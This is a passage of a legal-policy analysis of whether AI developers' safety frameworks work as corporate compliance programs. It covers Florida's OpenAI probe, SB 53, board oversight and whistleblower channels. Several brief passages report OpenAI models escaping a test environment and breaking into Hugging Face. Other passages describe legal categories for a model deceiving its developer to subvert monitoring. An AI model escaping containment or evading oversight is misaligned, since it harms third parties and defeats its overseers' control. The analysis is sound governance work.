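Developers can include ordinary crimes in their frameworks. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination in its framework, and the chipmaker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale in its own.

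Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that they wrote their frameworks for rare disasters, and that their lawyers deal with fraud and export law elsewhere. Adding expense fraud to the frameworks might also distract the people working on engineered pandemics. A prosecutor would presumably accept this division of labor if the company could produce the lawyers' risk assessment. But under the ECCP, prosecutors also ask whether a company manages AI risks as part of its wider risk management. A company would do badly on that question if its safety team and its lawyers had each assumed the other was handling a risk.

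The company would also have to keep its criminal risk assessment up to date. In the Department of Justice's announcement of the December 2026 memo, Attorney General Blanche warned that AI can create new ways for crimes to occur. A developer that last reviewed its criminal risks before it gave its models access to email and payment systems would have missed the risks created by that access.

### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

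Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI gives some idea of which company documents a prosecutor might want. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, is charged with first-degree murder and attempted murder, and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty.

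On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT for help choosing a gun and matching ammunition, and had asked when the campus would be busiest. These claims come from prosecutors' initial review of the chat logs.

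The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases the legal theory on Florida law, under which a person who aids, abets or counsels someone in committing a crime can be a "principal", as responsible as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Uthmeier was considering criminal liability for the corporation itself.

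This theory's weak point is that ChatGPT is not a person. Florida's standard jury instructions require that a helper consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something meant to assist it. Respondeat superior covers only the intent of a company's people, and there is no established equivalent for its software. To convict OpenAI as a principal to murder, prosecutors would probably need to find an employee who wanted the shooting to happen, which is very unlikely, or persuade a court to make new law.

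Florida also punishes killings through culpable negligence, which would not require intent. A prosecutor might argue that managers knew ChatGPT was helping people plan attacks and recklessly did nothing about it. Uthmeier's office did not mention this theory in its announcement, but the documents it subpoenaed would be more useful for proving this theory than for proving that anyone wanted a murder.

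For the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, the office demanded all of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on:

- users' threats to harm other people
- users' threats to harm themselves
- cooperation with law enforcement, including the reporting of past, present or possible future crimes.

It also asked for the dates of any changes. The period ends exactly a year after the shooting, so prosecutors will be able to compare the rules in force when it happened with what OpenAI did afterwards. Federal prosecutors make a similar comparison when they judge a compliance program.

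The office wanted organization charts and lists of ChatGPT employees for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. With these, prosecutors could work out who was responsible for each policy, which would help them find a person whose knowledge they could attribute to the company. The final item was everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available on the internet, and that it had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. In another statement, reported in WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, the company said that after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to law enforcement without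 waiting to be asked.

The point about public information resembles the reasoning behind OpenAI's weapons threshold, which treats a model as dangerous only if it adds to what people could already find. It is a weaker defense to a charge of aiding murder than it sounds, because easily available help can still be criminal if the helper intends the crime. The better defense is that nobody at OpenAI had that intent. The ordinary nature of the answers supports this, because a stranger's question about ammunition usually has an innocent explanation.

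### Where the Florida case stands

No charges against OpenAI had become public by early December 2026. The investigation was still under way on 8 September, according to *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026). That day, Uthmeier promised to push for new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. Uthmeier may doubt that existing law applies to OpenAI, although a prosecutor can believe a charge is possible and still want a clearer statute.

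Florida has moved faster in the civil courts. Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of negligence, failing to warn Floridians of ChatGPT's dangers and fraudulently misrepresenting how safe it was. On 28 September he asked a state court for a temporary injunction. As *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes it, the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and stop the company from misrepresenting its safety, reliability and accuracy. OpenAI responded that it was committed to working with states on industry-wide policies.

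The civil claims rely much more on what OpenAI told the public, and the state can pursue them without showing that anyone at the company wanted the shooting to happen. This supports the view that a developer is more likely to face legal trouble over its statements about safety than over its customers' violence.

People affected by the shooting have also sued OpenAI. In one federal case, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of a man killed in the shooting disputes the company's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a civil court decides what OpenAI could have known, its reasoning could influence prosecutors, but it would not settle whether OpenAI is criminally liable.

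### Whether OpenAI's policies covered the shooting

The Preparedness Framework did not cover this kind of harm. OpenAI had published Version 2 on 15 April 2025, two days before the attack. None of its three risk categories includes advice about ordinary firearms, and the attack killed two people, far fewer than the thousands in the framework's definition of severe harm. Following the framework perfectly would not have stopped ChatGPT from answering the same questions.

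OpenAI had other rules that were more relevant to the shooting. Its usage policies at the time prohibited using its services to harm others or to develop or use weapons. In August 2025, four months after the shooting, OpenAI said publicly that it sent conversations in which users seemed to be planning violence to a small team of reviewers. That team could ban accounts and might refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Uthmeier's subpoena covers rules like these. It does not name the Preparedness Framework, and none of its categories obviously includes the framework.

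If federal prosecutors applied the ECCP to a similar case, they would expect more than a rule telling customers not to hurt people. They would ask whether the company had considered how often people planning violence use its chatbot, how it tried to spot them, who could call the police and whether those people had any training. A service with so many users will have some who are planning attacks, so the company could hardly call the general danger unforeseeable.

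Finding the individual user who is planning an attack is much harder. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about guns in a week and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous, and the rest would mostly be hunters, sport shooters and people writing crime novels. Sending all these names to the police would itself cause a lot of harm. The Sentencing Guidelines require reasonable steps, and a company that could show how it had weighed these errors might meet that requirement even if it missed an attacker.

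It is also doubtful that the Guidelines require a developer to prevent its users' crimes. The commentary to section 8B2.1 says a compliance program aims to prevent and detect crimes for which the company would be vicariously liable, meaning liable for what people do on its behalf. If no one at OpenAI was an accomplice, the shooting was not one of those crimes. Omitting shootings from a framework is therefore a less serious defect under the Guidelines than omitting fraud, which a developer's own staff could easily commit. None of the federal documents binds Florida's prosecutors, so OpenAI has no formal claim to credit there even if its policies were excellent.

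### What California, New York and the EU now require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, comes closer than any other US law to making a framework a compliance duty. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the statute as quoted by METR.

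The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it identifies and responds to safety incidents. It must also address risks from the company's internal use of its models and describe the governance practices that make sure staff carry all this out. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers.

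The law's definition of catastrophic risk brings the frameworks a little closer to ordinary criminal law. It includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But it covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The Florida State shooting would not qualify because it had too few victims, and the type of help ChatGPT gave would probably rule it out too.

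SB 53 narrows the gap most on fraud. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The largest developers also may not make such statements about whether they are carrying out and complying with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

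Suppose a developer's framework calls for a test by outside experts before each release. The developer skips the test to meet a deadline, and an executive who knows this announces that the company has followed the framework. Before SB 53, skipping the test might have broken only a voluntary promise. Now both skipping the test and making the announcement could violate state law. Making the same statement to investors or a federal agency might also lead to federal charges for fraud or false statements. A company can therefore reduce its risk under both state and federal law by checking such announcements against its test records.

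The reporting duties are weaker. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

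Those conditions are hard to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody was hurt, and it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish the task. A compliance officer worried about hacking charges would want to know about the incident immediately, regardless of what state law required.

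Even for a reportable incident, a developer must submit little more than a date and a short summary. It could therefore meet all its state reporting duties and still lack the records that prosecutors should request under the December 2026 memo.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The EU AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, and its safety and security chapter requires them to have a framework that sets out when they will test their models, which safeguards they will use, who is responsible and when they expect to reach the next level of risk.

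| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

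The Code is more demanding than the American laws in two ways. It requires companies to set measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, whereas most of Anthropic's thresholds contain no figure. It also covers much smaller incidents: a company that finds its model contributed to a single death may have to send a first report within ten days. A shooting in Europe like the one in Florida could therefore require a report if there was a reasonable case that the chatbot's advice had contributed to it.

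The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. Walker and Lotz say the federal government has declined to enact guardrails, and the FRONTIER Act, which would impose duties on developers, is still a proposal.

### Whether a legally required framework is a compliance program

A defense lawyer could argue that complying with SB 53 is enough to show that a company has a compliance program, because the law requires it to write rules, follow them, put governance practices behind them and tell the truth about them. Anthropic even calls the document it published for SB 53 in December 2025 its Frontier Compliance Framework. That document covers cyberattacks as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control, so it is broader than the four thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The lawyer could add that ignoring an applicable regulation counts against a company under the Sentencing Commission's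 commentary, so obeying one should count in its favor.

The prosecutor would reply that the framework shows compliance only with SB 53. Section 8B2.1 requires a program to prevent and detect crime, while breaking SB 53 leads to a civil penalty. Companies in other industries have long had this problem. A chemical company may have to keep a detailed plan for preventing explosions at its plant. A good plan could help the company if prosecutors investigated an explosion, but it would help almost not at all if the company's sales managers had been fixing prices. Even a bank's program against money laundering, which is required by law and aimed directly at crime, does not show that the bank prevents bribery.

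The prosecutor has the better argument. A statute can require a company to have a framework, but whether that framework counts as an effective compliance program depends on which crimes it helps prevent. The defense would do better to make a narrower claim. If an employee lied about a model's safety tests, the records, reviews and outside assessments a developer keeps for SB 53 could be important evidence of a working program. They would also have some value in a hacking case, especially if the developer had monitored its models' behavior during tests. They would probably matter in an export case only if someone had stolen or copied the model, and they would be nearly irrelevant in a case about inflated revenue.

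Federal hostility to state AI laws need not rule out such credit. The Department of Justice's January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes President Trump's complaint that state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork of 50 regimes. A prosecutor who agrees with Trump can still give a company credit for what it did under SB 53. If a reviewer the company hired to comply with SB 53 caught a false safety claim before it reached a federal agency, that is evidence that the company can prevent fraud.

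## Board oversight and the authority of safety staff

Section 8B2.1(b)(2) requires a board that understands and oversees the compliance program, a senior executive responsible for it, and day-to-day managers with enough resources, authority and access to the board. The executive must be one of the company's "high-level personnel" (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2013), meaning people with substantial control over the company or a substantial role in making its policy, such as executive officers. Under the Commission's commentary, the day-to-day managers should report to the board at least once a year.

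Under the ECCP, prosecutors ask whether directors have compliance expertise, whether they meet compliance staff in private, and whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal. They would probably ask an AI developer whether safety concerns have ever stopped or changed a model release.

The frameworks create roles of this kind to manage catastrophic risk. A developer would still have to show who oversees its controls on fraud and exports, usually a general counsel or chief compliance officer. The framework roles remain useful evidence because they show how much power safety staff have over the people who want to ship a product.

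### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports of violations. In-house experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

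The board therefore usually learns of a decision after executives have made it. But the board and the trust must both approve the report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. However, the officer also judges what the policy means, and could presumably decide whether marginal risk played a big enough part to require a board vote. A prosecutor would probably prefer that someone else make that decision.

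Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A co-founder counts as high-level personnel and has plenty of authority, but is less independent from the business than a typical compliance officer. The board could learn of a problem from the quarterly updates it receives on reported violations of the policy, or from the prompt notice it gets of any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk.

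The trust's main power is choosing directors. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-2* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. A company organized by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) explained that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026.

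Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. That might be less of a defect in a prosecution than in a safety debate, since a former bank regulator probably knows more about compliance programs than most AI researchers do. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock market listing to put increasing pressure on the trust structure.

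### OpenAI

OpenAI divides the work differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The group might recommend releasing a model, running more tests or strengthening the model's protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior management can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. AI News reports that management is expected to act on the advice. But management can also decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay a release by withholding it.

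The board committee has more power. It can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt the release of a model. The committee is closer to the independent board committee in the White House accord than anything in Anthropic's policy is. It would still need to hear about a problem early enough to halt a release.

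Reports conflict on whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team to do the daily work. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

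Prosecutors could settle that dispute with organization charts and budgets. Even if the Financial Times was right, moving safety specialists into other teams isn't necessarily bad, because it may let them influence a model earlier. But the Guidelines require specific people to be responsible for the program, and OpenAI would have to say who they were after the change.

OpenAI can point to heavy spending on technical controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That spending would help show that OpenAI takes its models' behavior seriously, but not that anyone checks what the sales team tells federal agencies.

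### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its framework called for a response plan when a model reached an early warning level. Google governance bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, would review and approve the plan. The framework gave no specific role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

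Alphabet's board may well oversee these risks in other ways. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems by spending $500 million over ten years on compliance and setting up a board committee on risk and compliance. In a prosecution for fraud or price-fixing, that committee would probably matter far more than the AGI Safety Council. Google would need to show that the committee and the council were connected.

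xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had much thinner arrangements in the framework that METR compared in December 2025. The company said it intended to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, but did not explain who would approve a release or what it would report to the board. METR quotes xAI describing the thresholds and procedures it "may utilize", wording that leaves the company free not to use them. METR also found no conditions for halting development and no testing schedule.

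xAI's framework does rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, which makes failures easier to spot than under Anthropic's written arguments. Without a named decision-maker, though, it is unclear who would have to act when a model failed.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; its approval and the trust's are required in marginal-risk cases | Risk Reports, decisions, internal criticism, quarterly updates on violations |
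| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Senior management | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Whatever the committee requests or management reports |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Not specified | Internal councils | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI (late 2025) | Risk owners, once appointed | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Other rules also give directors a reason to pay attention to safety. In *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, Delaware's courts held that directors can be personally liable if, in bad faith, they set up no system for learning about legal violations, or ignore the warnings from one they have. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no process for monitoring food safety. Anthropic is a Delaware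 company, and its shareholders could argue that model safety is as central to its business as food safety is to an ice cream maker's. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking severe risks, and must give the people responsible enough money, staff and information. xAI signed that chapter, so it has promised European regulators more than it put in its own framework.

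### Who can change a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on amendments and management decides, subject to the board's oversight, as it does for decisions about models. If a rule would delay their product, executives at Anthropic can therefore propose to weaken it, and executives at OpenAI can approve the change themselves unless the board steps in.

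Both companies have loosened some rules since the start of 2025, although Anthropic has tightened others. Google DeepMind and OpenAI moved in opposite directions on manipulation.

| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking mass manipulation as a risk; allowed itself to adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Tied two thresholds to specific duties |
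| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves its main security standard had to stop | Nothing significant |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Nothing obvious | Added harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals did | Introduced Risk Reports; required board and trust approval in marginal-risk cases |
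| Anthropic, July 2026 | Ruled out a broader reading of its automated research threshold; stopped giving fully unredacted reports to all regular-clearance staff | Required itself to disclose each redaction |

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed manipulation from the framework's tracked risks. The Safety Advisory Group no longer had to assess it as one, but OpenAI could still restrict manipulation under its other policies.

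### OpenAI's clause on rival models

The other important change in April 2025 lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which AI News describes as above the industry norm.

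The clause was probably still in force in early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal duties in California and Europe and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after evidence that its Astra model might be nearing the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 framework when it assessed the model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.

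A prosecutor may see the clause as an excuse. A company cannot defend paying bribes by showing that its rivals pay them too, and a compliance program that allowed this would be worthless. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since the clause lets it adjust voluntary safeguards, not break the law. The clause would also be hard to abuse in secret, because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which would alert both the public and the board.

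### Badly drawn rules or inconvenient ones

Prosecutors expect companies to revise their compliance programs, but they would be more suspicious of a company that relaxed a rule just as complying with it was about to become expensive. Some of Anthropic's changes to its safety framework look like that kind of revision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 narrowed the company's main security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said the relevant dangers did not require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued, for example, that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to trick a publicly available model into helping than to steal one.

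The timing of the 2026 rewrite was also awkward. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. A rewrite of that size must have taken much longer than two weeks, so the February assessment is very unlikely to have prompted it, but the growing difficulty of applying the old rules could have.

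The developers' best argument is that nobody knew how to write these rules in 2023. Anthropic's first policy required tests to show that a model would still be well short of a dangerous ability even if it was scaled up sixfold. A year later, the company admitted that it had no technique for predicting this with confidence. It had also completed one round of tests three days late. It responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that short deadlines led to rushed work. Even the February 2026 version needed correcting by April, because readers could not tell whether its research threshold meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity.

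This is persuasive for the safety margin and the ambiguous wording. A rule that no one can apply doesn't make a company safer, so a prosecutor probably wouldn't object to its removal. It is much less persuasive for the promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, citing competition from less careful developers. That may be a good reason, but it means the company dropped the promise because of the harm that keeping it might do, even if it was concerned about harm to society as well as to itself.

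OpenAI set a better example with Astra. Although OpenAI was already rewriting its framework, it applied the existing threshold and designated Astra as its first "Critical" model, which meant stronger safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid suspicion could always apply the old rule to models already under test and the new rule only to later ones. Recording the reasons for an amendment before the test results come in would also help.

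### Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing

Anthropic's biggest recent threshold decision became public on 10 November 2026, when the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission, in a document for investors, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on its overall rate of progress and expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on expected as well as observed progress.

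The filing went through three versions in just over two weeks:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred in the past. It also said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models had been designated as exceeding it.

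A prosecutor investigating whether Anthropic had misled investors would want to know what changed between 2 and 10 November, who made the decision and when the directors heard about it. METR published an outside assessment of the acceleration on 5 November, which may be part of what changed. Zinner points out that readers cannot check the decision, because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts and did not say which future models it meant.

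The decision also weakens the suspicion that Anthropic rewrites its rules to avoid following them. In July the company made the threshold harder to meet by clarifying that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet it, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Four months later, shortly before its stock market listing, the company declared that it had met the threshold.

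The disclosure was less impressive. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Employees, customers and regulators would have had to read a long prospectus to learn that the company had passed one of its four main thresholds. Anthropic did promise further reports.

Securities law probably did more than the framework to get the directors involved. A majority of a company's directors must sign the registration statement for a stock offering, although someone else can sign amendments for them under a power of attorney. Investors can sue directors over a material falsehood in the statement unless the directors made a reasonable investigation. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, does not require the board to approve a finding that the company has met a threshold.

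It is also unclear which duties the decision triggered, beyond the logging and outside review that Anthropic plans at this threshold. The policy reserves some of its most demanding commitments for "highly capable" models, those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Because Anthropic based its decision on future models, it could argue that it has no highly capable model yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer can make that kind of judgment under the policy without board approval.

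## Reporting channels, retaliation and discipline

A researcher at Anthropic who thinks the Responsible Scaling Officer has misjudged a threshold needs a way to report it without losing their job. Section 8B2.1 requires a reporting system for suspected crimes, as well as training, incentives and discipline. The leading developers have built reporting systems, and OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of its own. The developers have disclosed much less about how they discipline people who break the rules.

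### What prosecutors look for in a reporting system

Under the Guidelines, the reporting system "may include" anonymous or confidential reporting, so a judge could in principle accept a system that offered neither. The ECCP is harder to satisfy because prosecutors ask whether the company has an anonymous channel and, if not, why not. They also ask whether staff know about the channel and feel comfortable using it, and how the company checks this.

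Since the September 2024 revision, prosecutors have also considered whether companies hinder whistleblowers, according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. They ask whether the company trains staff on whistleblower law as well as on its own rules, and whether an employee who took part in misconduct but reported it is treated differently from the others involved.

A hotline that nobody calls could mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts it. A company can find out which by surveying its staff anonymously, or by submitting a test report and seeing what happens to it.

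### Channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, contractors and interns, and sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" includes fraud, bribery and security violations, as well as intentional violations of company policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. "AI Safety Concerns" include unsafe model behavior, gaps in testing and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. Staff can report either kind anonymously through an Integrity Line, and the Compliance team can write back without learning who they are.

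The policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, investigators collect documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether someone broke a law or a policy. For a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right decision-makers had enough information. They can take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but the policy states that this process is not a formal investigation.

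That is a sensible way to handle two researchers who disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, but a poor way to find out whether a manager skipped a required test. A deliberate breach of the framework seems to belong in both categories, and whoever receives the report may not yet know whether the breach was deliberate. Reports of a model breaking into another company's server could raise the same problem, because they would look like reports of unsafe model behavior, while a prosecutor would want to know which managers had foreseen the break-in. OpenAI could fix this by opening a formal investigation whenever a report suggests that someone may have broken a rule on purpose.

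AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also found no appeals process, no performance measures and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from the legal department. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had already pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through the same lawyers who would have to defend the company.

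Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has published its policy for the anonymous channel, but AIWI notes that this policy covers only violations of the framework, and that Anthropic handles other lawbreaking under policies it had not made public. A salesperson who heard a colleague lie to a customer about a test result might therefore need a different channel, whose quality outsiders cannot judge.

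Anonymous reports about Anthropic's framework go through an outside company's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also helps decide whether to release models, so a report could go to the person it criticizes. Anthropic's October 2024 framework called for a way to take complaints about the officer to a director instead, which is the right remedy if staff know about it.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November should make it easier for employees to report fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to set up a way for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting and auditing.

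Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff could use the channels in Google's Code of Conduct, which prohibits retaliation. A company-wide system may be better than a channel that covers only AI safety for reporting ordinary crime, but it is less clear whether the people who run the company-wide system could recognize a serious problem in a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities.

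| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public policy covers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Violations of the framework | Google's general Code of Conduct |
| Who first handles a report | Compliance, for reports through the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified for AI safety |
| Published figures on use | None known | None known | None known |

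The missing usage figures would matter less if staff clearly trusted the channels. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. AIWI campaigns on this subject, so a company might reasonably want better evidence, which it could get by surveying its own staff. It could also show prosecutors its usage figures in private.

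### What California protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include someone who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, but not a payroll clerk.

SB 53 protects covered employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law, for instance by lying about whether it followed its framework. An employee can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report. These protections do not cover disclosures to a journalist or an outside safety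 organization.

The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the person who made a report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused in a report must not receive it. Directors can therefore learn about problems that executives might prefer to keep quiet.

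Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by keeping a notice on display at work or by sending a written one every year. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a hard standard to meet, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

In January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not expressly promise the monthly updates, the quarterly reports, the yearly notice or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice. It also appears to let all staff use the anonymous channel for these reports, which is more than the law requires.

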